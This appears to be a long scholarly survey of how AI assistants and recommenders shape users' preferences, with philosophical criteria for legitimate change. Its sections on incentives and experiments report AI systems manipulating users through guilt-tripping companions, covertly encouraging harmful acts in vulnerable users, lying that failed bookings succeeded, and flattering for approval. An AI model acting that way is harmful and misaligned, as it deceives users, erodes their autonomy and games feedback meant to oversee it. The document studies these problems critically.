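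Personalization removes the common complaint that a single default suits some people badly. In *Brave New World?* (2025), Sunstein argues that personalized choice engines can protect people from harm they would do to their future selves while preserving their autonomy. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he warns that self-interested companies might use these engines to exploit the biases the engines should correct, and he calls for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

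Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to that paper, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Liberals in the tradition of Mill and Hayek defend free choice partly because each person knows her own situation best. An engine that knew it better would weaken that defence, even if people kept the right to refuse its advice. Rules against manipulation might also miss one form of the problem of the changed judge. If Mary follows honest recommendations for ten years, her idea of a good health plan may come largely from the engine, and her approval would then be weak evidence, as Alice's is.

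### How large the effects are

These arguments would matter less if nudges had little effect. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of $d = 0.43$. The statistic $d$ is the difference between the nudged and control groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At 0.43, the average person in the nudged group does more of the encouraged behavior than about two-thirds of the control group.

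Published studies can give too rosy a picture, because researchers and journals tend to leave disappointing results in the drawer. Small studies make this worse, since they reach statistical significance only when the measured effect happens to be large. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how results go missing. They ran the analysis on all the estimates, and again with only the most precise estimate from each study:

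| Type of nudge | Uncorrected $d$ | Corrected, all estimates | Corrected, most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's title is easy to misread. For nudges as a whole, the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as one above zero, so there is no evidence either way. The evidence against an average effect is strong for information nudges but inconclusive for structural ones. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied within most categories, so some nudges may work well even where the average effect is zero.

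Replication Index's reanalysis, *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), challenges the correction, which assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Because 91% of the estimates are positive, the method implies that many negative results went unpublished. A lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, would also fit the data. Without assuming a bell curve, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 for positive results, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.60. This is a fair criticism of the near-zero figure, but a planner can't predict the next nudge's effect from an average that leaves out the negative results.

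Pooling reviews instead of individual studies hasn't resolved the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) summarizes work by Hu and colleagues, who combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost exactly zero when they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They acknowledge that this correction can go too far. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) found no effect of social-norm messages about health after correction. One of Sunstein's examples is a student who drinks less once her university tells her how little most students drink, and such messages now look like one of the less reliable ways to change behaviour.

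The best evidence comes from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), which covers every trial, published or not, run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. A typical trial compared a redesigned letter or email with the usual one and counted how many people then took an action such as getting vaccinated. Across 126 trials and more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. In 26 comparable papers from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

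The academic experiments were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. In the final version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. They attribute most of the rest to differences between the nudges, since academics more often worked face to face. The academic average also depends heavily on one paper. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on the blog Data Colada, showed that dropping that paper lowers the average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

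The 1.4-point figure is an average over ordinary letters. It leaves out defaults, which tend to have larger effects but which government units can rarely change. If all of ChatGPT's weekly users faced the same choice, a 1.4-point change would alter about 17 million people's decisions.

New results on environmental behaviour show a similar pattern. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of the effects of measures such as information campaigns and comparisons with neighbours. After correction, they estimated a 98% probability that the average effect is zero, although an analysis using fewer correction methods was inconclusive. The evidence from the 11 estimates for nudges in the narrow sense was also inconclusive.

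Almost all these studies measure what people did, such as whether they enrolled, and few check whether people's preferences changed. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that nudges work better when they point towards something the person already wanted, which suggests that ordinary nudges more often help people act on a preference than give them a new one. It also reports that telling people about a nudge does not seem to weaken it, so an assistant's developers can't easily justify hiding a nudge by claiming that disclosure would stop it from working.

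### What makes a pattern dark

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website designs that trick people into doing things they didn't mean to do. Many lists of examples soon followed. *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) identifies six attributes common among them. The first four in the table alter the user's set of choices, and the last two alter what she knows about those choices. The examples in the assistant column are invented.

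| Attribute | On a website | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Accepting takes one click and refusing takes five | It places an order at once but questions every cancellation |
| Restrictive | Users can subscribe online but must telephone to cancel | It will book only through one partner |
| Covert | A poor third option makes the expensive one look reasonable | It picks weak alternatives to a sponsor's product |
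| Unequal treatment | A game lets players who pay skip obstacles | It gives franker advice to subscribers |
| Deceptive | A countdown timer restarts when it reaches zero | It claims that it will be lonely without the user |
| Hiding information | A fee appears on the last page | It leaves a drawback out of its summary |

These attributes alone don't separate dark patterns from nudges. Automatic enrolment in a pension is asymmetric, because joining takes no effort and leaving takes some. On screen, it may look identical to a pre-ticked insurance box and differ only in who gains. Mathur and her co-authors therefore also ask what harm a design does to users' welfare or autonomy, to society, or to the aims of regulation.

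Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how well such designs work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Nearly 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy and then were offered a paid data-protection plan. In the group that could simply accept or decline, 11% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns, including an "accept" button labelled as recommended and a decline option that made them say they did not want to protect their data. In that group, 26% accepted. A third group also had to sit through screens about identity theft before they could refuse, and 42% accepted.

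These effects are much larger than those of the government letters, though the comparison is loose because this was a survey with a fictitious offer. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 did not clearly change how many people accepted, which suggests that they weren't weighing the plan's merits. The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version did not, and people with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. A company that watched only for complaints could conclude that the mild version was harmless.

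In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately. Hiding the price in small print, wording a question confusingly and making refusal laborious all worked well, but urging people to act at once did not. The effective techniques get people to sign up without persuading them that the plan is worth having. Someone who later finds the charge on her bank statement can therefore still judge that she is worse off, so the design fails the "as judged by themselves" test. The test would be less useful against a design that had also made her fond of the plan.

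### From screens to conversations

An assistant's first suggestion works much like a default, since taking it is easier than asking for others. Unlike a cafeteria, which shows everyone the same layout, an assistant can arrange the options differently for each user and rearrange them after every reply. In *'Hypernudge'* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung describes how systems that collect data continuously can tailor a nudge to one person and keep adjusting it. She argues that this makes them far more powerful than fixed nudges. The trials of letters and emails neither confirm nor refute her claim, because almost none of them adapted to the recipient like this. They therefore don't establish 1.4 points as a ceiling for assistants.

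Conversation also makes it harder to apply Hausman and Welch's distinction between persuading people and working around their reasoning. An assistant influences people largely by giving reasons, which resembles persuasion even when the choice of which reasons to stress decides the outcome, as it did with Thomas's doctor. An inspector can see that a website's "decline" button is small and grey, but she would have to compare many conversations to find out that an assistant tends to leave out the case against something.

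Kran and colleagues (2025) tried to make such comparisons systematic with *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour. These include favouring the developer's own products, trying to keep the user talking, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase it. Other language models judged the replies. Across 14 models from five companies, 48% of replies showed the behaviour being tested, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common, at 79% of the relevant replies, and sycophancy the least, at 13%.

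These rates don't show how often users meet dark patterns, because the prompts were chosen to provoke them, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark also uses the term "dark pattern" loosely. One of its categories is harmful content, which may benefit nobody, and a model that distorts a text while rewriting it might simply be bad at rewriting. On a shopping site we can usually infer a motive from who profits, but the same behaviour in a language model may be a commercial choice, a side effect of training or an error. Its effect on the user may be the same whatever the cause.

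Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, provide a clearer case. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes in six popular apps and found that in about four out of ten, the companion replied with a tactic that might delay the user's departure. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted at something she would miss, such as a new photograph, or carried on as if she had not said goodbye. One app, built to support wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so the technology does not make them unavoidable.

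The researchers then had American adults chat with a companion that used such tactics when they tried to leave. The most effective tactic produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral farewell did. Participants stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Some said they would be more likely to stop using the app. These replies exploit good manners, since many people feel they should answer a friend who asks a question as they leave, whereas a website that obstructs cancellation exploits impatience.

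By the participants' own account, then, the extra minutes did not mean that they liked the conversation. A system that learned what users want from how long they stay would still count those minutes as a success.

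## Why would an assistant shape preferences if nobody intends it?

A designer can make an assistant guilt users into continuing a conversation, but the same behaviour can appear without anyone intending it. If developers reward a system for results that depend on what its users want, training can favour behaviour that changes what those users want. Carroll and colleagues formally modelled when this happens.

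### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe a system that learns from rewards. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in ($S$), the actions the system can take ($A$), the probability of each next state after each action ($T$), and a reward function that scores every step ($R$). Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon ($H$).

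For an assistant, the reward function stands for what the user wants, and in an ordinary MDP it never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

The new element, $\Theta$, is the set of evaluative states a person can be in. Each state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same dinner suggestion can score well with a person in one state and badly with the same person in another. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ include moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods of learning from people's feedback can't separate them. The transition rule becomes

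$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The system's current action affects both the next state of the world and the next state of the person. If an assistant keeps suggesting fish to a vegetarian, the world state $s$ might record what is in her fridge, and the personal state $\theta$ might record how she feels about fish.

On this account, a policy influences someone if her evaluative states develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. An incentive for influence exists when every policy that maximizes the chosen total also influences the person. This definition does not depend on what the developers intended.

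The model also makes explicit that if a person's judgement changes halfway through, somebody has to decide which judgement to use when scoring each step. An ordinary MDP leaves this choice implicit.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which leaves him with his natural outlook or returns him to it. His scores depend on his outlook when the system acts:

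| Bob's outlook | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | +10 |
| Altered | +100 | −100 |

One way to add up the scores is to judge each step by the outlook Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

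Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time roughly score each piece of content by the user's preferences when he sees it, since those preferences determine whether he clicks. This method counts Bob's original preferences only once, though it sounds reasonable because he is the one living through each moment. He scores the first piece of conspiracy content at −100, but it changes his preferences, and he scores every later piece at +100.

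| Horizon | Total if the system always shows it | Total if the system never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | +10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | +20 |
| 3 steps | +100 | +30 |
| 4 steps | +200 | +40 |

With three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Training can find this policy without any concept of conversion, because it only has to try different sequences of actions and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Sequences that begin with conspiracy content have higher total scores.

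The result depends on the altered Bob being easier to please. Suppose a person gives $a$ points per step if left alone and $b$ points per step once changed, and the first influencing step costs $c$. Influence then pays when $-c + (H-1)b > Ha$, which for $b > a$ means

$$H > \frac{b + c}{b - a}$$

With Bob's numbers, the threshold is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. If the altered Bob gave only 20 points instead of 100, influence would take 13 steps to produce a higher total reward, and if he gave 10 or fewer, it never would. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people who can change once and not change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

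Carroll and colleagues object that defending the outcome because Bob ends up with more of what he wants treats the convert's +100 and the sceptic's −100 as amounts on one scale, an assumption many philosophers and economists reject. The sceptic could not protect himself by scoring his conversion at −1,000 either, because the convert could raise his own scores in return. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows only that the incentive can exist. How often it does depends on how real people change and what real systems reward.

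### Scoring everything by Bob's first outlook

A natural response is to ignore the altered Bob and score every step by the outlook he had at the start. This is the initial reward:

$$U_{IR} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

This works well if Bob starts with his natural outlook. Over four steps, leaving him alone scores +40 and always showing him conspiracy content scores −400, so the best policy leaves him alone.

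But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences. Always showing him conspiracy content now scores +400 over four steps, and never showing it scores −400. If a friend then talks him out of his beliefs, he will rate the next piece of conspiracy content at −100, but the system will still count it as +100. The highest-scoring policy therefore pulls him back into those beliefs. This is called lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not end it, because once he has been pulled back, he will say that he wants the content.

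Initial reward can even cause people to lose the preferences it is supposed to protect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. The best assistant, judged by his present ambition, talks him into writing poetry and keeps him at it, although he would rate each day of it at −10. Carroll and colleagues also compare six other objectives, and each permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

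Developers approximate initial reward when they learn a user's preferences once and then train an assistant to satisfy that fixed record. An assistant that keeps following a two-year-old note in its memory does something similar without further training.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increases total reward only over three or more steps, so developers could try to prevent it by limiting the horizon to one or two steps. This protects Bob if he still has his natural outlook, but not if he is already a conspiracy theorist, because showing him more conspiracy content immediately scores +100.

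Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the horizon matters. A longer horizon lets the system discover more kinds of influence, since training over five steps can't reward a plan that takes ten. It also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss, as in Bob's case. Both effects are reasons to prefer short horizons. But a longer horizon can also take into account downsides of influence that a short one misses, in which case the short horizon is more dangerous.

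Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest headline earns 4 points each time, while a misleading one earns 5 the first time but disillusions the reader so much that everything afterwards earns 1. Clickbait scores higher over one step (5 to 4) but lower over two (6 to 8), so a system with the longer horizon would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

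Changing the horizon affects every kind of influence at once. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to make people use it compulsively. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the system has an incentive to influence people at horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not at shorter or longer ones, so a developer who tested only a few horizons could miss the incentive.

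Simulations suggest that how far ahead a recommender plans often affects how much it shifts preferences, rather than whether it shifts them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders on simulated users. The one that maximized long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. When recommendations were random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. The simulated users followed Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, so the results show what would happen if that theory were right.

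Flattery from an assistant can work like clickbait. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, argues that affirming replies do well in short-horizon evaluations even when they endorse a belief that is becoming detached from reality. After the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help against flattery that users come to regret, but it offers less protection against influence they come to like, because Alice, soothed into unhealthy eating, is satisfied in the long term too.

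Other developers are optimizing for longer-term results for commercial reasons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender of Pins, the images people save on Pinterest. Its ideal reward is 1 if the user comes back or stays active within a set time after a recommendation, and 0 otherwise. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) says existing ways of training chatbots neglect the long-term value of conversations, and proposes a method meant to increase users' involvement and loyalty. Neither objective distinguishes a user who returns because the system serves her well from one who returns because it has changed what she wants.

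### What happened when models trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would produce this sort of behaviour. The experiment began with Llama 3 8B, a small model whose developers had already trained it to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

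In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot began to give it within a few rounds. The researchers then made most users reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

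In a simplified example, good advice pleases 98 users out of 100 and encouragement pleases the other two, so a chatbot can please all 100 only if it tells the two groups apart. The model did this using background details about each user, which an assistant with a long memory also has plenty of. The result held even when those details no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible.

A second setting is closer to Bob's case. Users asked an assistant to book something, such as a flight, but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, which left them with no failed booking to complain about.

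Adding safety examples to the training data also barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

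No real person took part in the experiment, so it shows what a model can learn to do to obtain approval, but not whether anyone's preferences would change as a result. Training also covered only one or two steps of conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models were not noticeably more harmful. The long-horizon incentive in Bob's example therefore remains largely untested in language models.

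### Later evidence about the incentive

Six months later, a version of the problem reached real users of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward signal based on users' ratings had helped to weaken the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users in a trial before the launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of the good results, even though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The episode shows that training on users' approval can reinforce the wrong behaviour in a working product, but not that the model singled out vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' models did.

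*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much sycophancy has causes other than training on human preferences. The study examined three open models at each stage of their training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate sample answers, and finally to produce the answers that people prefer. After the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. On a test of personal advice, one model scored 41% before the imitation stage, 77% after it and 74% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

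This is good evidence that human approval doesn't cause all flattery. But the models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and their developers had used fixed sets of comparisons, not live ratings from users. Sample answers also often come from other chatbots, so one model can learn habits that an incentive produced in another.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers. In three datasets, they did so only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than they preferred the less agreeable one, and most often the two answers were equally agreeable. When a user had made a mistaken moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but slightly negative in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. The strength of the incentive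 to be agreeable therefore depends on whose approval counts and what they are judging.

### Incentives, commercial aims and side effects

Shaping can result from a trained incentive or a provider's commercial aim, or it can be a side effect of ordinary use. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive includes accidental influence, but it helps to reserve "trained incentive" for cases in which changing the person is what raises the reward. In those cases, developers can weaken the incentive by changing the reward, but this may do little about shaping that has other causes.

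A developer's commercial aims guide what it rewards in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's effort to make its chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the developers also selected training examples by predicting whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long trials, seven of eight new models increased engagement, and the best raised engagement depth by 19.4%.

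Those results don't show that Meta changed anyone's preferences. The models also became much better at following the instructions for each character, which may be one reason people used them more. But the same aim might also reward more worrying behaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The messages may not have caused the extra length, since people already attached to a chatbot both talk longer and express romantic interest. But if chatbots can prolong conversations by encouraging romance, a provider that rewards length will get more romance without asking for it.

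An assistant can shape preferences as a side effect, without any incentive to influence users or goal of keeping them engaged. People often settle a preference only when someone asks about it, so Kanwal and Tran count the asking itself as an influence. Suppose a user with only a vague idea for a holiday asks an assistant for help, and it asks whether she would like a beach or a city. The question is sensible and the assistant gains nothing from her choice, but she may settle on a beach without considering the mountains.

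Design goals that sound harmless can have side effects too. A developer might train a model to be warm just to give it a kinder tone, but *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user had also stated a mistaken belief.

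Personalization can have the same effect without further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile just before her message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations that revealed someone else's personality also increased it, while long analytical texts slightly reduced it. So the models were doing more than fitting their answers to the particular user. Personal material seems to make them more agreeable in general, and an assistant with memory routinely adds such material to its input.

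## When is a change in someone's preferences legitimate?

An assistant can change what its users want even if nobody means it to, so good intentions don't tell us which changes are acceptable. Nor can we object to every change an assistant causes, because books, teachers and friends change people too. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for telling the acceptable changes from the rest, and four cases help to compare them:

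- Maya is twelve and finds mathematics dull. Her parents hire a tutor, who picks puzzles he thinks she will enjoy and answers her questions honestly. A year later she solves problems for fun.
- Tom is lonely and downloads a companion app, hoping it will make him more confident around people. Whenever he stays away, it sends messages about how sad it has been without him. After six months he misses it when he is out, prefers it to his friends, and is happy with that.
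- Alice asks for help to be healthier, as in the earlier example, but her assistant soothes her worries until she is content with eating badly.
- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video feed drifts towards clips about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

### Approving of the new preference

One obvious criterion is whether the person approves of her new preference when she reflects on it. The idea owes much to Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes ordinary desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from desires about desires, such as wanting not to want one. Frankfurt focused on what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be what moves her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better. This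 is a desire about a desire, but it isn't a second-order volition because he doesn't want to act on the craving.

Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The first hates his craving and fights it, so when he takes the drug he acts against his own will. The second never considers whether he wants the craving. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says this willing addict takes the drug freely, because he wants the craving to be what moves him.

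Tom is much like the willing addict, except that somebody else's product gave him the craving. Frankfurt says in a footnote that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. So Tom may be acting freely when he stays in with his companion, and the company may still be to blame. But Frankfurt was explaining when a person acts freely, not when others may change that person's desires.

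It is also unclear why people's desires about their desires should take priority over the desires themselves. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that a person could resolve a conflict between the two by changing either one. Someone whose parents taught her to be ashamed of resting might do better to lose the shame than to give up resting.

### Accepting how it came about

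Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues that it matters how a person's desires came to agree with one another. Brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, he says, and she might build her whole life around them, but their coherence would not make them her own.

Christman therefore looks at how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

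Alice's new contentment fails the first condition. She had asked for help getting healthier, so she would surely have objected if she had noticed the assistant soothing her out of that goal. Maya would probably not have minded if she had noticed her tutor choosing puzzles to win her over. Tom is harder to judge, because he saw the messages and went along with them. If his loneliness kept him from thinking clearly, the change in his preferences fails the second condition, but someone has to decide whether loneliness counts as inhibiting reflection or is one of his reasons for wanting company.

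The second condition is essential, though. Christman considers a simpler test, on which a desire is a person's own if she still identifies with it after learning where it came from. He rejects it because strong enough conditioning could make her identify with the desire even then. Mele objects to Christman's conditions because they require rational reflection only about the desire's past. Christman replied in correspondence that he also wanted to require some rationality in the present. In 2007 he revised the test again, so that it depends on whether a person would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on its history.

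### Steering the change oneself

A person can accept a process without having much control over it. Nora Ammann makes control central to legitimacy in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI and changing values. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where it concerns how institutions exercise power. We can think an election was legitimate and still dislike the winner. Similarly, she argues, we can judge how someone came to love jazz without deciding whether jazz is worth loving.

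Ammann's main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at concerts, but his friend's enthusiasm makes him suspect he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann distinguishes the two cases by how far each person determined the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meeting with the cult, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose.

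The example of Finley also comes from Ammann, who finds it ambiguous. Finley did not set out to like jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped the feed, and such feeds can become compulsive. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. Maya's case is also difficult for Ammann's account. Unlike Daniel, Maya did not sense that she was missing anything, and her parents decided whether the lessons continued. Ammann calls her account provisional and names parenting and education as areas where she still wants to test it.

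Ammann also argues that preventing a change can be wrong. She writes that AI systems should "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases". A society that stopped people from exploring new ways of life would restrict their freedom even if it fully satisfied their present desires. Ammann adds John Stuart Mill's argument that people have reason to protect their ability to change their minds, since they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

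An assistant could prevent someone's preferences from changing just by serving their current ones well. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which an explicit measure of what someone cares about gradually replaces the thing itself. A student who watches her grades may stop noticing whether she is curious, because grades don't record curiosity. She is then less likely to discover that the measure leaves something out. In Ammann's example for AI, George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it picks hobbies that fit the values he already has, he may never come across one that would have given him new values.

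The wrong is less clear here than in Elsa's case, because every list of suggestions leaves something out and George can still hear about pottery from a neighbour. The argument that George is wronged becomes stronger as the assistant replaces his other sources of ideas, or if it keeps serving his old tastes after he has told it he wants to change.

### Asking permission first

If people can want to change, a system might find out how they want to change before it influences them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender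 that never showed him a mushroom recipe would satisfy his present taste but keep him from changing it.

People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Someone might be happy for a good cookery writer to get her to like mushrooms, but not for an advertiser to do it by making her feel unsophisticated. Both would leave her with the same preference, so her objection is only to the advertiser's method.

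Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender should ideally predict how an item will change someone and ask her before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about what a film contains, though not about how it will affect them. They also suggest that a system should tell users what it has inferred about them. If it infers that someone likes 1970s musicals, she can tell it that she watched one by accident.

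Tom's app and Alice's assistant both fail this criterion, because Tom wanted to be more confident around people and Alice had given an explicit instruction. Maya's and Finley's cases are harder to judge, because neither had a relevant meta-preference. Maya's parents gave permission for her, as parents usually do. Nobody asked Finley, and a feed would be unusable if users had to approve every possible change in their tastes.

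A stated meta-preference doesn't settle every case either. Franklin and colleagues say a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a person who mildly wishes she cared less about football probably doesn't want her assistant to hide the scores.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Most people would agree that manipulating someone is a bad way to change her mind, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Persuasion gives her reasons and leaves the choice to her, while coercion leaves her only one acceptable option. She can see both of these happening, but manipulation depends on her not seeing it.

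Susser and his co-authors distinguish manipulation from open temptation using the example of a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one version, her friends parade martinis in front of her until she has one. In the other, her friends want to keep her sober, so they post articles about how fattening alcohol is, knowing that she will see them, and she decides not to drink. They say that only the second group manipulates her, because she knew the first group was tempting her and could take that into account, but she didn't know the articles were part of a plan.

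Many people would judge the two groups the other way round. But the view explains what is wrong with hidden influence. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues similarly that unconscious influence interferes with autonomy because it prevents a person from correctly understanding why she has her preference.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because a guilt trip can work on someone who knows what is going on. Tom's companion uses guilt trips, so whether it manipulates him depends on whether manipulation must be hidden. Ashton and Franklin also reject that requirement. They side with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who think people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. An influence can also be hidden without being manipulative. A patient may be unaware of what a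 nurse does during an operation, but that doesn't make the nurse a manipulator.

Klenk admits that hiddenness neatly separates manipulation from coercion, so anyone who drops it as a criterion needs a replacement. He proposes that manipulation is always careless influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report a related view in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need not be aware that they are manipulating anyone, and need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it.

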